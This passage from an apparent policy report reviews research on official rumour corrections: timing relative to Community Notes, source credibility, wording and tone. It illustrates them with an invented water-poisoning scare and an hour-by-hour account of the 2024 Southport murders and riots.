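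A note is attached to a single post, but a rumour can appear in hundreds. X copies notes to other posts that use the same image or video, but rumours in text are harder to follow, and rumours also move between platforms. In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network, for 340 claims that had received notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims there, in 916 posts. The figure depends on their search method and a two-week window, so it isn't an estimate of how often rumours move between platforms in general.

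In that study, however, 438 of the 916 Bluesky posts appeared after a helpful note already existed on X, so anyone able to attach the note could have done so immediately. Ministries also face the same rumours repeatedly, and a two-hour limit is much easier to meet for a claim they have already investigated.

### A statement on the ministry's own account

When a ministry posts a rebuttal on its own account, the middle term of the approximation, the share of later viewers who see the correction, is much smaller. Most people who see the false post don't follow the ministry, and nothing in the post leads them to the rebuttal. Suppose the water company from the earlier example answers the poisoning rumour after two hours, with 85% of reposts still to come, and one in twenty of the people who later see the rumour has also seen the company's statement. If the statement affects those people as much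 as a note would, it reduces lifetime reposts by 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.46, or about 2%. A note that appears under the post after sixteen hours would reduce them by 9%.

The company's two-hour statement would have to reach nearly a quarter of the rumour's later viewers to match that late note. The one-in-twenty figure is invented for the example, and real figures will vary enormously. A national emergency broadcast might reach most of the country, while a lunchtime post on a department's account may reach journalists and a few thousand followers. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 finding that over half of American adults had never visited a fact-checking website, which suggests that few people look for corrections.

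The assumption that a separate statement works as well as a note is probably too optimistic. Someone deciding whether to repost sees the note but has to remember the ministry's statement. A separate statement also puts less pressure on whoever wrote the false post to delete it, because people reading the post can't see that anyone has contradicted it.

For these reasons a ministry may gain more by getting its facts onto the false post than by publishing them an hour sooner. It can reply under the post, ask the platform for a label, or publish the evidence on a page that note writers can cite. Limited evidence suggests that the last option saves time. In their submission to the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, de la Fuente and colleagues cite a finding by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita that notes linking to a fact-checker appeared about 90 minutes earlier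 on average than other notes. Those notes may have covered easier cases, and the finding concerns independent fact-checkers, whom raters may trust more than a ministry.

Officials can't depend on community notes, because they don't control which notes X publishes, and Meta's version began only in the United States. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, concludes that notes could improve debate if Meta runs them at sufficient scale and speed and protects them against manipulation. It also warns of the risks of introducing them in countries experiencing a crisis or conflict, where governments are likely to issue the most rebuttals.

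### Direct evidence on official corrections

Few studies have measured how official statements affect the spread of rumours. During the 2024 hurricanes, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) ran a "Rumor Response" page to rebut false claims about its work. De la Fuente and colleagues report that many of the falsehoods kept spreading and reached millions of people. The page didn't stop the rumours, but without a comparison we can't tell whether they would have spread further if FEMA hadn't responded.

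*Know it to Defeat it (2021)* comes closer. It examines health rumours on the Chinese platform Weibo during the COVID-19 pandemic and attempts by institutions and ordinary users to debunk them. Those attempts were effective overall, but counter-rumour posts by media outlets sometimes increased discussion of a rumour in the short term. More discussion does not necessarily mean more belief, since it includes posts mocking the rumour. A ministry that judges its rebuttals by the number of posts on the subject could therefore conclude that a successful rebuttal had failed.

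*Detection and Resolution of Rumours in Social Media*, a 2017 survey of the field, describes research on a rumour after the 2011 earthquake in Japan that the rain might contain harmful chemicals. Tweets repeating the rumour became less common once corrections appeared. But this was a single case, and the rumour might have faded anyway.

Governments could produce better evidence from records that their rebuttal teams probably already keep. For each rumour, they would need to publish when the post appeared, when the team found it, when the reply went out, and how many reposts there were at each point. X made the studies of Community Notes possible by releasing the equivalent times. With similar records from India's ministries, researchers could test whether replies within two hours slow a rumour more than replies the next day.

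## Who should issue the correction

Once a ministry or police force has the facts, it can publish them under its own name or pass them to someone doubters may believe more readily, such as a doctor, a newspaper or a political opponent. An institution trying to reply within hours may not have time to find someone else. Most experiments on this question compare health agencies, broadcasters, newspapers and politicians, and few test a government answering an accusation against itself.

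### Expertise, trustworthiness and self-interest

A source's credibility depends on at least three things. Expertise means being in a position to know the answer. Trustworthiness is the audience's sense that the source generally tells the truth. Self-interest is what the source stands to gain if people believe the statement, and it can change from one rumour to the next even when the source's knowledge and reputation stay the same.

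The water company in the invented poisoning case has expertise, because its engineers found the burst main. It has trustworthiness if its past notices proved accurate, though it could lose much of that trustworthiness with one false denial. But it isn't a disinterested source if the rumour blames the company. Governments are often in the same position, since they hold the relevant records but are also accused in the rumour.

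In *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, Susmann and Wegener (2022) note that earlier research suggested a retraction works better when it comes from a trustworthy source but no better when it comes from an expert one. They point out that most of the experts in those studies had a vested interest in the retraction, which may have hidden the value of their expertise. That explanation would fit the stadium story in Prike and colleagues' experiment, where a city spokesperson surely knew the budget but also had a reason to protect it.

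*Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2025) argues that it is rational to keep relying on a retracted claim if its source is more credible than the source of the retraction. A resident who heard about the poisoning from a nurse at the local hospital might sensibly believe the nurse over the company. But in *Can you believe it?* (2021), false claims sometimes kept a substantial influence even after retractions that participants rated as highly credible.

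### Health agencies, a newsroom and friends

The best evidence for official sources comes from health agencies correcting rumours in which they had no obvious stake. The Institute for Public Relations summarises a 2017 experiment by Vraga and Bode in which 1,384 people looked at a simulated Twitter feed containing a false story about the Zika virus. Corrections containing the same information came from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an unknown user, or both.

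The CDC's correction reduced belief in the false story, but the unknown user's did not. Belief fell furthest when the user's correction came first and the CDC's second. When the user's came after the CDC's, the two together reduced belief slightly less than the CDC's alone. The institute calls this a backfire effect, although belief still fell. An agency therefore has good reason to correct a rumour even if someone else already has.

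Participants did not find the CDC less credible for correcting the story. But at the time, the CDC was one of the most positively viewed US government agencies. Andrews, Walter and Atad (2026) note in *Should We Retire the Concept of Source Credibility?* that science has since become more polarised and expert authority has eroded. The same experiment might therefore turn out differently today.

A news organisation also did well in *Seeking formula for misinformation treatment in public health crises*, in which van der Meer and Jin (2020) compared one with the CDC. They told 700 American adults about a new virus, invented for the experiment, and showed them an article claiming that it was not a severe threat. A control group read nothing else. The rest also read a correction, attributed to the CDC, the news agency Reuters or a Facebook friend, saying that the threat was severe.

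Corrections from the CDC and Reuters persuaded people more than the friend's did. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the severity of the outbreak at an average of 5.82 after the CDC's correction, 5.47 after Reuters' and 4.71 after the friend's, compared with 3.68 in the control group. But their intentions to take precautions showed no statistically significant differences, averaging 5.68 after the CDC's correction, 5.65 after Reuters', 5.57 after the friend's and 5.45 in the control group.

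The corrections were probably more effective because the virus was invented, so nobody could have held a prior opinion about it. They were also meant to make people worry more, while officials responding to a panic have to reduce worry, which may be harder for an authority that would benefit from calm.

### Readers who distrust the source

A source's average effect can hide opposite reactions among people who trust it and people who don't. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* (Bruns, Dessart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this split in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland. In October 2022, 5,228 participants each read a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some first read a prebunk about common misleading techniques. Others read a debunk afterwards, which covered those techniques and rebutted the article's claim. A control group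 read neither. Some prebunks and debunks named the European Commission as their source, and the rest named no source.

The messages roughly halved the odds that someone would strongly agree with the false claim, with or without the Commission's name. On average, the name made no significant difference to agreement, to how credible people found the article, or to their willingness to share it, either to endorse or criticise it.

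Putting the Commission's name on a debunk made it more effective at lowering the article's credibility among people with high trust in the EU, and less effective among people with low trust. The messages lowered the article's credibility by a little over one point on a scale from 0 to 16, and each standard deviation of trust changed the effect of adding the name by about half a point. If the name makes no difference for someone with average trust, it would therefore remove somewhat less than half of the debunk's benefit for someone one standard deviation below average.

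This is the best available estimate of how much an official label weakens a correction among distrustful readers, but it is shaky. In separate analyses of each country, the result was statistically significant only in Greece. A similar pattern for agreement with the claim disappeared when the researchers controlled for other characteristics, and they found no such pattern for prebunks or for sharing. They also urge great caution because they measured trust at the end of the experiment, after the messages could have changed it. Four of the eight authors worked at the Commission's own research centre, although the team had registered its main analyses in advance. None of the six false claims was an accusation against the Commission.

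People with less trust were also more likely to believe the false claims to begin with. A one-standard-deviation difference in trust was associated with about as large a difference in agreement with them as a prebunk produced. This is only a correlation, but Bruns and colleagues recommend that institutions invest in building trust as well as in corrections. They also recommend reaching distrustful groups through people those groups already trust, such as healthcare professionals.

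A larger experiment found a similar split for public broadcasters, which European states own or subsidise. *When are Fact-Checks Effective?* (Van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 13,347 people in 16 countries. Participants read a false claim by a radical-right party that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020, when in fact they had fallen slightly. Most then read a fact-check, either from their country's public broadcaster or from EuroFacts, an independent organisation the researchers had made up. The fact-check lowered belief in the increase by 1.29 points on a five-point scale, and who published it made no difference on average.

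People who rated their trust in the broadcaster below five out of ten were more persuaded by EuroFacts. The study's estimates imply that for someone with no trust in the broadcaster, the EuroFacts version lowered belief by 1.21 points and the broadcaster's version by 1.03, still about 85% as much. Among people with complete trust, the broadcaster's version was slightly more effective, lowering belief by 1.46 points compared with 1.38 for EuroFacts.

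Participants had to look at the fact-check, however, whereas someone who distrusts a broadcaster can normally ignore its fact-checks. The source may affect who reads a correction more than whether it persuades those who do, and these experiments could not detect that.

Attributing a correction to a partisan newspaper made little difference to its effect in a British study. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (Horvath, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,841 people during the 2017 general election campaign about a claim that migrants from the EU had put the National Health Service under unprecedented pressure. Three groups read the same fact-check, which explained that other costs were far larger. It was attributed to an independent fact-checking organisation for one group, the left-wing *Guardian* for another and the right-wing *Daily Telegraph* for the third. Belief moved towards the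 correct answer by 0.19, 0.28 and 0.30 points respectively on a five-point scale, and the differences between the sources were not statistically significant. A follow-up survey, an average of 16 days later, detected no effect from any version.

The one exception to the weak source effects was among people who had voted to leave the EU. They were unlikely to change their minds when the fact-check came from *The Guardian*, but they did when it came from the *Telegraph* or the independent organisation. Corrections seem to lose the most effect when readers see the source as belonging to the other side, and a government's opponents may see a ministry that way.

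### Unexpected allies

If people discount a source that gains from being believed, they should give extra weight to one that speaks against its own interests. The political scientist Adam Berinsky tested this idea on a rumour about President Obama's health care reform. In August 2009 Sarah Palin, a former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote that officials on a "death panel" would decide who was worthy of care. Obama, who knew the bill well but was also its chief advocate, contradicted the rumours at public meetings that month. Polls found that 30% of Americans believed the story in August 2009 and 33% in July 2010.

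*Rumors and Health Care Reform* (Berinsky, 2015) describes a May 2010 experiment in which people in an online panel read one of four news stories or none. The first story contained only the rumour. The second added a correction from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organisation for older Americans. The other two included that correction and a quotation from either a Republican senator, John Isakson, or a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer. Participants then said whether they thought the reform required elderly patients to meet officials to discuss "end of life" options including euthanasia. *How to Handle Rumors* (Cooperman) gives the results for the 876 people who passed two attention checks.

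| What people read | Rejected the rumour | Supported the reform |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 57% | 51% |
| Rumour only | 46% | 42% |
| Rumour and non-partisan correction | 60% | 46% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 69% | 48% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 60% | 37% |

The Republican's quotation was the most effective among both Democrats and Republicans, though these subgroups were small. This suggests that Democrats weren't simply following their own party's politicians. Berinsky concludes that readers used the senator's party to judge how credible the quotation was, because a Republican had little to gain by defending a Democratic president's bill.

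The Republican correction had a modest lead. Among attentive readers, its nine-point advantage over the Democratic correction was not statistically significant, and its advantage over the non-partisan one was borderline. In the full sample, which included people who had failed the attention checks, the three corrections were about equally effective. A week later, the share rejecting the rumour after the Republican correction had fallen by about ten points, and the groups no longer differed significantly. In a second experiment that October, with 1,000 people, Berinsky found that the benefit of the Republican correction had again disappeared after a month.

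Using an obvious ally may carry a risk. Support for the reform was significantly lower after the Democrat's quotation than after the Republican's. Cooperman says that the Democratic correction backfired, but support in that group was not significantly lower than among people who had read only the rumour. The Democrat's correction also increased the share of people who rejected the rumour.

Isakson had a stake in the provision on end-of-life care, since he and Blumenauer had both helped draft it. His denial was surprising because of his party. It also followed a factual correction in the same story, so the experiment tested whether an ally's denial adds to the effect of the facts, not whether it can replace them. The same is partly true of Carey and colleagues' election experiments, in which politicians from the losing side helped to raise confidence in the result.

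Allies like these are hard to find within two hours. Both quotations came from a debate that had been going on for months. When a rumour is two hours old, an opposition politician has probably not seen the evidence and would be right not to vouch for it.

### Official sources in China

China's government censors the media, and its name may give a correction more credibility there than a Western government's name would in its own country. *Correcting Science Misinformation in an Authoritarian Country* (Yu, Shen and Min, 2022) reports a March 2020 experiment in which 3,000 Chinese internet users saw a false claim about genetically modified crops or 5G, followed by a correction that seemed to come from one of six Weibo accounts. Participants rated the correction's believability on a five-point scale. It averaged 3.51 when it came from the State Council, China's cabinet. Averages for the other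 accounts ranged from 3.18 for a celebrity and for a popular science outlet to 3.26 for a scientist. A market-oriented newspaper scored 3.22, no better than an ordinary user.

A formal tone also scored higher than a conversational one with exclamation marks and emoticons, at 3.33 against 3.20. The difference appeared mainly for 5G, the newer topic, and among people who opposed the technology. But people's existing views mattered far more than source or tone. Supporters of the technology rated the correction at 3.84 and opponents at 2.85, a gap about three times as large as the widest gap between sources.

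Yu and colleagues asked people whether they believed the correction, not whether they had stopped believing the false claim, and did not include a control group that saw no correction. Some participants may also have been reluctant to say in a survey that they doubted the State Council. The result also may not apply to lower levels of government. *In Punishment We Trust* (Chen and Lu, 2024) reports an experiment with 493 Chinese internet users in the winter of 2022–23, in which COVID-19 corrections from a local government were no more credible than those from local media.

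Chen and Lu also examined 2,938 posts debunking COVID-19 rumours on Weibo. Government accounts wrote 61% of them and media accounts 21%, and 55% of the posts gave no evidence. In the experiment, stating that the authorities had punished whoever spread the rumour raised credibility the most, by 0.54 points on a seven-point scale. Such a threat is not evidence of whether the rumour is true, so the ratings may partly reflect the government's power.

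*Wedging and Chilling*, a working paper about an episode of online protest in China, reports that people shared less information about the incident after an official rebuttal, especially if they were critical of the government. Their beliefs stayed largely the same, but a ministry that counted only posts and shares would have considered the rebuttal a success.

Rumours about the government itself are the hardest for an official source to answer. Huang (2017), in *A War of (Mis)Information*, surveyed Chinese internet users in two studies and found that such rumours lowered trust in the government. Official rebuttals generally reduced belief in the rumours, but they often failed to restore trust unless the government produced solid and vivid evidence or won the endorsement of public figures whom people saw as independent.

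### When to let others speak

Huang's result and Berinsky's both support bringing in outsiders when a rumour accuses the government. For other rumours, the case for waiting for a better messenger is weak. In van Erkel and colleagues' experiment, using the less suitable source reduced the fact-check's effect by only about 15%, even among the most distrustful readers. Estimates for Community Notes suggest that a few hours' delay can reduce a correction's effect on reposts by much more. The comparison is rough because belief and sharing are different outcomes, but it favours publishing under the institution's own name first and seeking support from others straight afterwards. In the Zika experiment, corrections from two sources could also work better than a correction from one, although there the agency's came last.

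The institution often has to issue the correction itself because only it has the facts. At first, only the police know whether they have arrested someone, and only the water company knows what its engineers found. A doctor or journalist who denies the rumour before seeing the institution's records can only vouch for the institution. If the denial turns out to be wrong, people will also trust that doctor or journalist less in the next emergency.

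Independent fact-checkers depend on official records too. The text that van Erkel and colleagues attributed to EuroFacts relied on figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. If Eurostat had published nothing, an independent organisation would have had little evidence to answer the claim. A government that stays silent so that fact-checkers can respond may deprive them of the information they need.

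Institutions can divide the work by what each can know for itself. The water company would publish the location of the burst main, the times of its tests and the full results as soon as it had them. A university laboratory could then test its own samples from household taps, and the hospital could say whether it had treated anyone for poisoning. Residents who distrust the company would then have evidence that doesn't depend on its word.

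These outsiders help only if they are free to disagree with the company. If residents learn that the company wrote the laboratory's statement, they will have reason to doubt both organisations. A trusted name also attracts impersonators, so the hospital should publish its statement on its own website, where residents can check that it is real. Because a laboratory needs time to collect and test samples, the company would have to arrange access and agree on publication long before any rumour starts.

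## What the correction should say and show

A trusted source can still issue a poor correction. If the water company says only that reports of poisoned water are untrue, it rejects the rumour's explanation for the brown water in residents' sinks without giving them another.

### Filling the gap

The mental-model account of continued influence predicts this problem. Under that account, people tend to keep believing in a retracted cause until something replaces it. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the account in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, using a story similar to the water company's case.

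Hey and colleagues had 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because of dead fish in the water, and that a company had dumped toxic chemicals there. A second source then said there was no evidence against the company, but didn't offer another cause. After each statement, participants were asked how they understood the situation. The influence the accusation still had on their understanding after the retraction helped explain how strongly they later agreed with the accusation.

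Whether a statement came from a credible journalist or a less credible blogger mattered only if participants knew the source before they read the statement. An official correction should therefore begin with who is speaking and how they know.

*Exploring factors that mitigate the continued influence of misinformation* (Kan, Pizzonia and colleagues, 2021) measured how much it helps when a correction replaces the false detail with a new one. In the first experiment, 248 students read short messages about a minibus accident, one of which said the passengers were elderly. Some later read a police correction, which either named the false detail or said only that the information about the passengers had been wrong. Some versions of each kind added that the passengers were schoolchildren. A second experiment, with 258 students, used the same design with a burglary and a supposedly stolen minivan.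 The table shows how many people in each group still gave the false answer when asked directly.

| Correction | Passengers were elderly | Minivan was stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Vague, no replacement | 95.6% | 66.0% |
| Named the false detail, no replacement | 38.1% | 2.3% |
| Vague, with replacement | 4.9% | 14.6% |
| Named the false detail, with replacement | 6.7% | 2.4% |

In the minibus story, 96.7% of people who saw no correction gave the false answer, so the vague correction achieved almost nothing. Its readers weren't necessarily being stubborn, because it didn't identify which detail was wrong.

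Naming the false detail was enough for people to answer the direct question about the minivan correctly. But on open questions about the burglary, people referred to the stolen minivan less often when the correction had included a replacement for the false detail. Only the correction that both named the error and replaced it reduced these references to the level of people who had never read about the theft.

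The benefit of adding a replacement explanation is less certain than the benefit of being specific. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, gave 78 people the warehouse-fire story. A plain correction and one blaming arson instead both reduced references to the false cause, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the one blaming arson worked better. Those two groups had 21 and 25 people, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

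These corrections came from police officers in invented stories, so they are closer to official statements than most fact-check research is. They suggest that a team with two hours to respond and no known cause should still say exactly which claim is wrong, then add the cause when engineers find it.

### Short and detailed corrections

The usual evidence for detail is a meta-analysis by Chan, Jones and colleagues (2017), *Debunking*, which pooled 52 samples with 6,878 participants. Its effect sizes are in standard deviations, where 0.8 is conventionally large:

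- false information shifted beliefs and attitudes by 2.41 to 3.08;
- corrections shifted them back by 1.14 to 1.33;
- after the correction, 0.75 to 1.06 of the false information's influence remained.

More detailed corrections had larger effects, but the falsehoods they addressed also kept more influence afterward. The correction effect is the difference between people who saw only the falsehood and people who also saw the correction, while the remaining influence is the difference between people who saw both and people who saw neither. Together they roughly add up to the falsehood's original effect, so both can be larger only if the falsehood had more effect to begin with. Perhaps researchers wrote longer corrections for more elaborate falsehoods. The pattern comes from comparing studies, and nobody had randomly assigned the amount of detail.

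The meta-analysis also rests on a narrower base than its 52 samples suggest. They came from 20 experiments in eight research reports, on subjects such as robberies, a warehouse fire and political candidates, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release *Debunking study suggests ways to counter misinformation and correct ‘fake news’* (2017). Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, overstates the case in that release when she says that calling something false "or providing a brief explanation is largely ineffective". Kan and colleagues' vague correction with a replacement was a single sentence, and it left only 4.9% of readers with the wrong answer. The evidence better fits a literature summary in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, which reports that one-sentence refutations beat plain retractions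 and that longer ones appear to do better still.

A ministry should not expect effects above one standard deviation either. Corrections of scientific claims do help, with an average effect of 0.39 (confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50), according to *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Chan and Albarracin, 2025). A later meta-analysis by two of the same researchers had become known for finding that corrections did not work, because its average of 0.11 was not statistically significant. *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (Butler, DeGutis and colleagues, 2025) objected that this average combined how far corrections moved people with how much of the falsehood's influence remained, which was counted as a negative. The reply defends the combined average as a measure of whether corrections fully overcome the falsehood, but both sides agree that corrections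 help. Even 0.39 may be too high, because Chan and Albarracin found signs that researchers leave studies of failed corrections unpublished.

Effects can be far smaller for the kind of reply people actually see under a post. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* (Altay, Andı and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,000 people each in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom in March 2021. Participants saw nine real Facebook posts about COVID-19, six of them false. For one group, four of the false posts had a short comment from another user correcting them. A second group saw the same comments with a link to a news organisation's fact-check, including its headline and source. A third group saw no corrections. All participants used four-point scales to rate how accurate each claim was and how likely they were to share the post.

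| Fall compared with no correction | Belief, comment only | Belief, comment and link | Sharing, comment only | Sharing, comment and link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brazil | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| India | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

Only the two effects of the linked comment in India were statistically significant. With the countries combined, adding the link made no significant difference to either measure. Altay and colleagues point out that British participants hardly believed the false claims to begin with, which left little to correct. Participants also couldn't open the links, so the experiment tested the effect of seeing a link's headline, not of reading the article.

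The comments came from ordinary users, and a health ministry's name might have carried more weight. But replying with "This is false" and a link had little effect here, so a ministry's reply needs to include the facts themselves.

### Precise labels

The poisoning post is partly true because the taps are running brown. Labeling the whole post "false" could seem to deny what residents can see, and they might reasonably conclude that whoever applied the label hadn't looked.

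Two experiments in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* support labelling true and false details separately. The corrections labelled the false detail as false, the true detail as true, or both. All three formats worked better than no correction. Belief in the false headlines rose again after a delay with every format, but it stayed lowest, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, when readers had seen both details.

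What officials call the correction may also matter. *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits* reports an experiment in which a correction of a scientific claim worked better when framed as a fact-check than as a disagreement between scientists. Institutions should be careful about using the word "fact-check", because it suggests an independent review, which a water company reviewing its own water can't offer. The company can still avoid the weaker framing by saying what its tests found rather than that it "disputes" the post.

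### Repeating the false claim

The articles tested in *Debunking health myths on the internet* followed the old advice to mention a myth as little as possible. They kept the myth out of the headline, warned readers before stating it, and limited how often they repeated it.

But repeating a false claim while correcting it can help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes earlier work in which retractions worked better when they reminded readers of the original claim, probably because seeing the two together makes the contradiction obvious. In the paper's own experiment, 74 students read news stories while a camera tracked their eyes. Some retractions gave only the new cause of a fire, for instance, while others first recalled that early reports had blamed arson. Students read faster with the reminder and remembered the event better, which suggests that it helped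 them fit the new information into the story. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) found no harm in repeating a misconception in its retraction, and no single format that worked best.

Repetition alone can make a claim feel truer, even to people who know it is false, so the APA's consensus statement advises repeating a falsehood only to correct it, and only briefly, with the correction more prominent. It also notes evidence that corrections work equally well whether the myth or the fact comes first. A ministry might still lead with the fact, since some people will see only the headline or a screenshot of it.

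The bigger risk for officials is giving an obscure rumour an audience, as may have happened with some Community Notes.

### Tone

Bode, Vraga and Tully (2020), in *Do the right thing*, tested whether a rude correction fails. In September 2018 they showed 610 people a simulated Twitter feed containing a meme claiming that pasteurising milk kills its nutrients. One group saw no replies. The other groups saw two users correct the meme with the same facts and links to American health agencies. Depending on the group, the replies were neutral, sympathetic about how confusing the subject is, or insulting, calling the poster stupid and an idiot.

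All three versions reduced belief in the claim by about the same amount. The insults made the original post look ruder as well.

This does not justify rudeness from a ministry. The participants were bystanders, not the person insulted, and the researchers did not test whether rudeness puts people off the subject. The insults were also between strangers, so they can't show how people would judge an official who insulted a member of the public. In Yu and colleagues' Chinese experiment, where the State Council was among the sources, a formal tone did slightly better than a chatty one. A team with two hours should spend them on the facts rather than on redrafting the opening sentence.

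In the same experiment, the second reply added that pasteurised milk is also safer, which the meme hadn't mentioned, and people who read it were less likely to believe that raw milk is safe. So a correction can also address a related rumour. If the water company expects people to claim next that boiling removes the rust, it can answer that in the same statement.

### Discrediting the source of the claim

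Officials are often tempted to attack whoever started a rumour. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, found that this can work. In their first experiment, 292 people read invented news stories, such as one in which a researcher recommended a drug for menopause symptoms. In some versions a gynaecologist said the claim was wrong. In others she revealed that the drug's maker had funded the researcher, or she did both. Participants' later reliance on the claim, on a scale from 0 to 10, averaged:

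| Version of the story | Reliance on the claim |
|---|---|
| False claim, unchallenged | 6.87 |
| Source discredited | 5.17 |
| Claim corrected | 4.62 |
| Both | 4.17 |
| No false claim | 4.11 |

Correcting the claim and discrediting its source together left people relying on the claim no more than if they had never read it, but the correction alone achieved most of this effect. A second experiment, with 564 people, found that exposing either a conflict of interest or a record of false claims reduced reliance, though exposing a poor record had less effect when the source was a media outlet than when it was a person.

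Ecker and colleagues avoided political stories, and they cite a study in which discrediting opponents of vaccination had no effect on misperceptions about COVID-19. They also report that it makes no difference to a correction whether it blames the falsehood on deceit or on an honest mistake, the question examined in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*

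In the experiment, a doctor with no stake in the drug exposed somebody who had one. A ministry answering an accusation against itself does have a stake, so readers can dismiss its attack on the accuser as self-serving. The ministry would also rarely know within two hours why somebody posted a rumour. If that person turns out to be a parent frightened by a glass of brown water, public attention will shift to the ministry's attack. Officials do better to discredit the material where they can prove it is misleading, for example by showing that a photograph comes from another city.

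### Videos, pictures and humour

There is little evidence for the advice to answer a video with a video, though it seems sensible because people who watch short clips may never open a written statement. The video-order experiment tested only video corrections of false videos, so it can't show whether written corrections would have done worse.

To respond quickly, the water company can publish a hundred-word correction while somebody is still driving to the burst main with a camera. It can then add footage of rusty water coming out of the broken pipe, which viewers can judge without taking the company's word for it.

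Taiwan is the best-known example of a government with rules on the format of corrections. Audrey Tang, who oversaw digital policy there as a minister, has described guidelines that limit ministries' replies to about 200 characters with two images, and a policy called "humour over rumour". Tang's favourite example is from early 2020, when a rumour that mask production would use up the material for toilet paper set off panic buying. The premier, Su Tseng-chang, published a cartoon of himself wiggling his bottom, with the message that everybody has only one, and a chart showing that masks and toilet paper used different materials. According to Tang, the panic died down within a day or two.

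This is an official's account of a success, and it doesn't compare the cartoon with a plain reply to a similar rumour. The panic buying could also have stopped because people had already stocked up. Even if the cartoon worked, the joke may not be the reason, because the cartoon also gave a replacement fact.

The measured effects of humour are more modest. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes an eye-tracking experiment on tweets correcting a false claim about the HPV vaccine. People looked longer at a humorous image than at a serious one, but their eye movements over the correction itself did not differ. A joke may therefore draw more attention to the picture but not to the facts, unless the picture contains them. Humour is also a poor fit for a poisoning scare, when some readers will have sick children.

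### Rewriting the water company's denial

Suppose the company's first draft reads:

> Reports of poisoned water are untrue. We urge residents not to spread rumours.

By eleven, two hours after the post, it could publish this instead:

> This 11 a.m. update is from the water company's engineers and laboratory. Rust from a burst main on Mill Road has turned the water in Eastfield brown. Our engineers found the burst at 6 a.m. A post claiming that poison turned the water brown is false. We tested samples from three pumping stations this morning and found no toxin. We are now testing water from household taps in Eastfield. Until we have the results, please drink bottled water or use the tanker outside the library. We will post again here at 1 p.m., whether or not the results are in.

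| Change | Finding behind it |
|---|---|
| Says first who is speaking and how they know | A source's credibility counted only when readers knew it beforehand (Hey and colleagues) |
| Gives rust and the burst main as the cause | Fewer people kept the false detail when they had a replacement (Kan and colleagues) |
| Accepts that the water is brown and denies only the poison | Corrections that marked both the true and the false details lasted best (*Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*) |
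| States the rumour once, after the facts | Repeating a claim is safe when the correction is more prominent (APA) |
| Adds the test results | More detailed corrections had larger effects (Chan and colleagues) |
| Stops scolding residents | Tone did not change belief, so the space can go to facts (Bode and colleagues) |
| Promises an update at 1 p.m. | Corrected beliefs creep back, so people need to meet the correction again (APA) |

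The sentence about household taps has the least experimental support, because the corrections in these experiments presented their facts as settled. It is included for accuracy, since clean samples at the pumping stations don't prove that every tap is safe. If a household sample fails at four o'clock, the eleven o'clock statement will still have been true, and residents will have been drinking bottled water in the meantime.

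The company needs a shorter version to post as a reply under the rumour:

> The water in Eastfield is brown because of rust from a burst main, not poison. Samples from three pumping stations contained no toxin. We are still testing household taps, so please drink bottled water for now. We will give the next update at 1 p.m.

The institution can add a link to the full statement, but given Altay and colleagues' results, it should assume that most people will read only the reply.

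## Silence and false denials

The water company could publish a good statement by eleven because its laboratory had results and nobody had told it to withhold them. Institutions often lack the facts or the freedom to release them. Waiting creates an *information vacuum*, a period when the public wants facts about an event and authorities release few or none. But an institution that speaks too soon may deny something that turns out to be true.

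In Britain, the argument about official silence centres on three murders in Southport, a seaside town in north-west England, and the riots that followed.

### Southport, hour by hour

Shortly before noon on Monday 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old with a knife attacked a children's dance class and killed three girls, aged six, seven and nine. Police arrested him at the scene. By the evening, people on social media were sharing an invented name for him, "Ali Al-Shakati", and saying he was an asylum seeker who had come to Britain by boat. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 30,000 mentions of the name on X, from over 18,000 accounts, by 3 p.m. on Tuesday.

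The Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) includes an account of those days given to MPs by Serena Kennedy, chief constable of Merseyside Police, the local force. The force did release the suspect's age, the area he lived in and the place of his arrest. At a press conference on Monday evening, Kennedy described him as originally from Cardiff because she did not yet know whether he was born there. Within several hours she knew that he was, and the force updated its statement. On Tuesday it announced that the name circulating online was wrong.

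That announcement identified the false detail but gave no other name in its place. In Kan and colleagues' experiments, corrections that only identified the false detail worked less well than those that also replaced it.

About 1,000 people came to a vigil in Southport on Tuesday evening. Police had seen messages calling people onto the streets, but the messages named ten different places and three different dates, and officers had dressed for a community event. About 70 people who had not come to mourn left the vigil, gathered outside the town hall and set off towards the mosque at 7.40 p.m. Officers formed a line around the mosque while people were inside. The violence began within seven minutes of the crowd's arrival, about 32 hours after the murders.

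Kennedy recalled that by Wednesday evening there had been disorder in three other cities. Prosecutors were about to charge the suspect, and she wanted to announce his religion and his parents' religion along with the charge. Nothing suggested that he was Muslim, and Muslims across the country were facing hate crimes. Merseyside alone recorded about 170 hate crimes that week, up from about 130 in a normal week.

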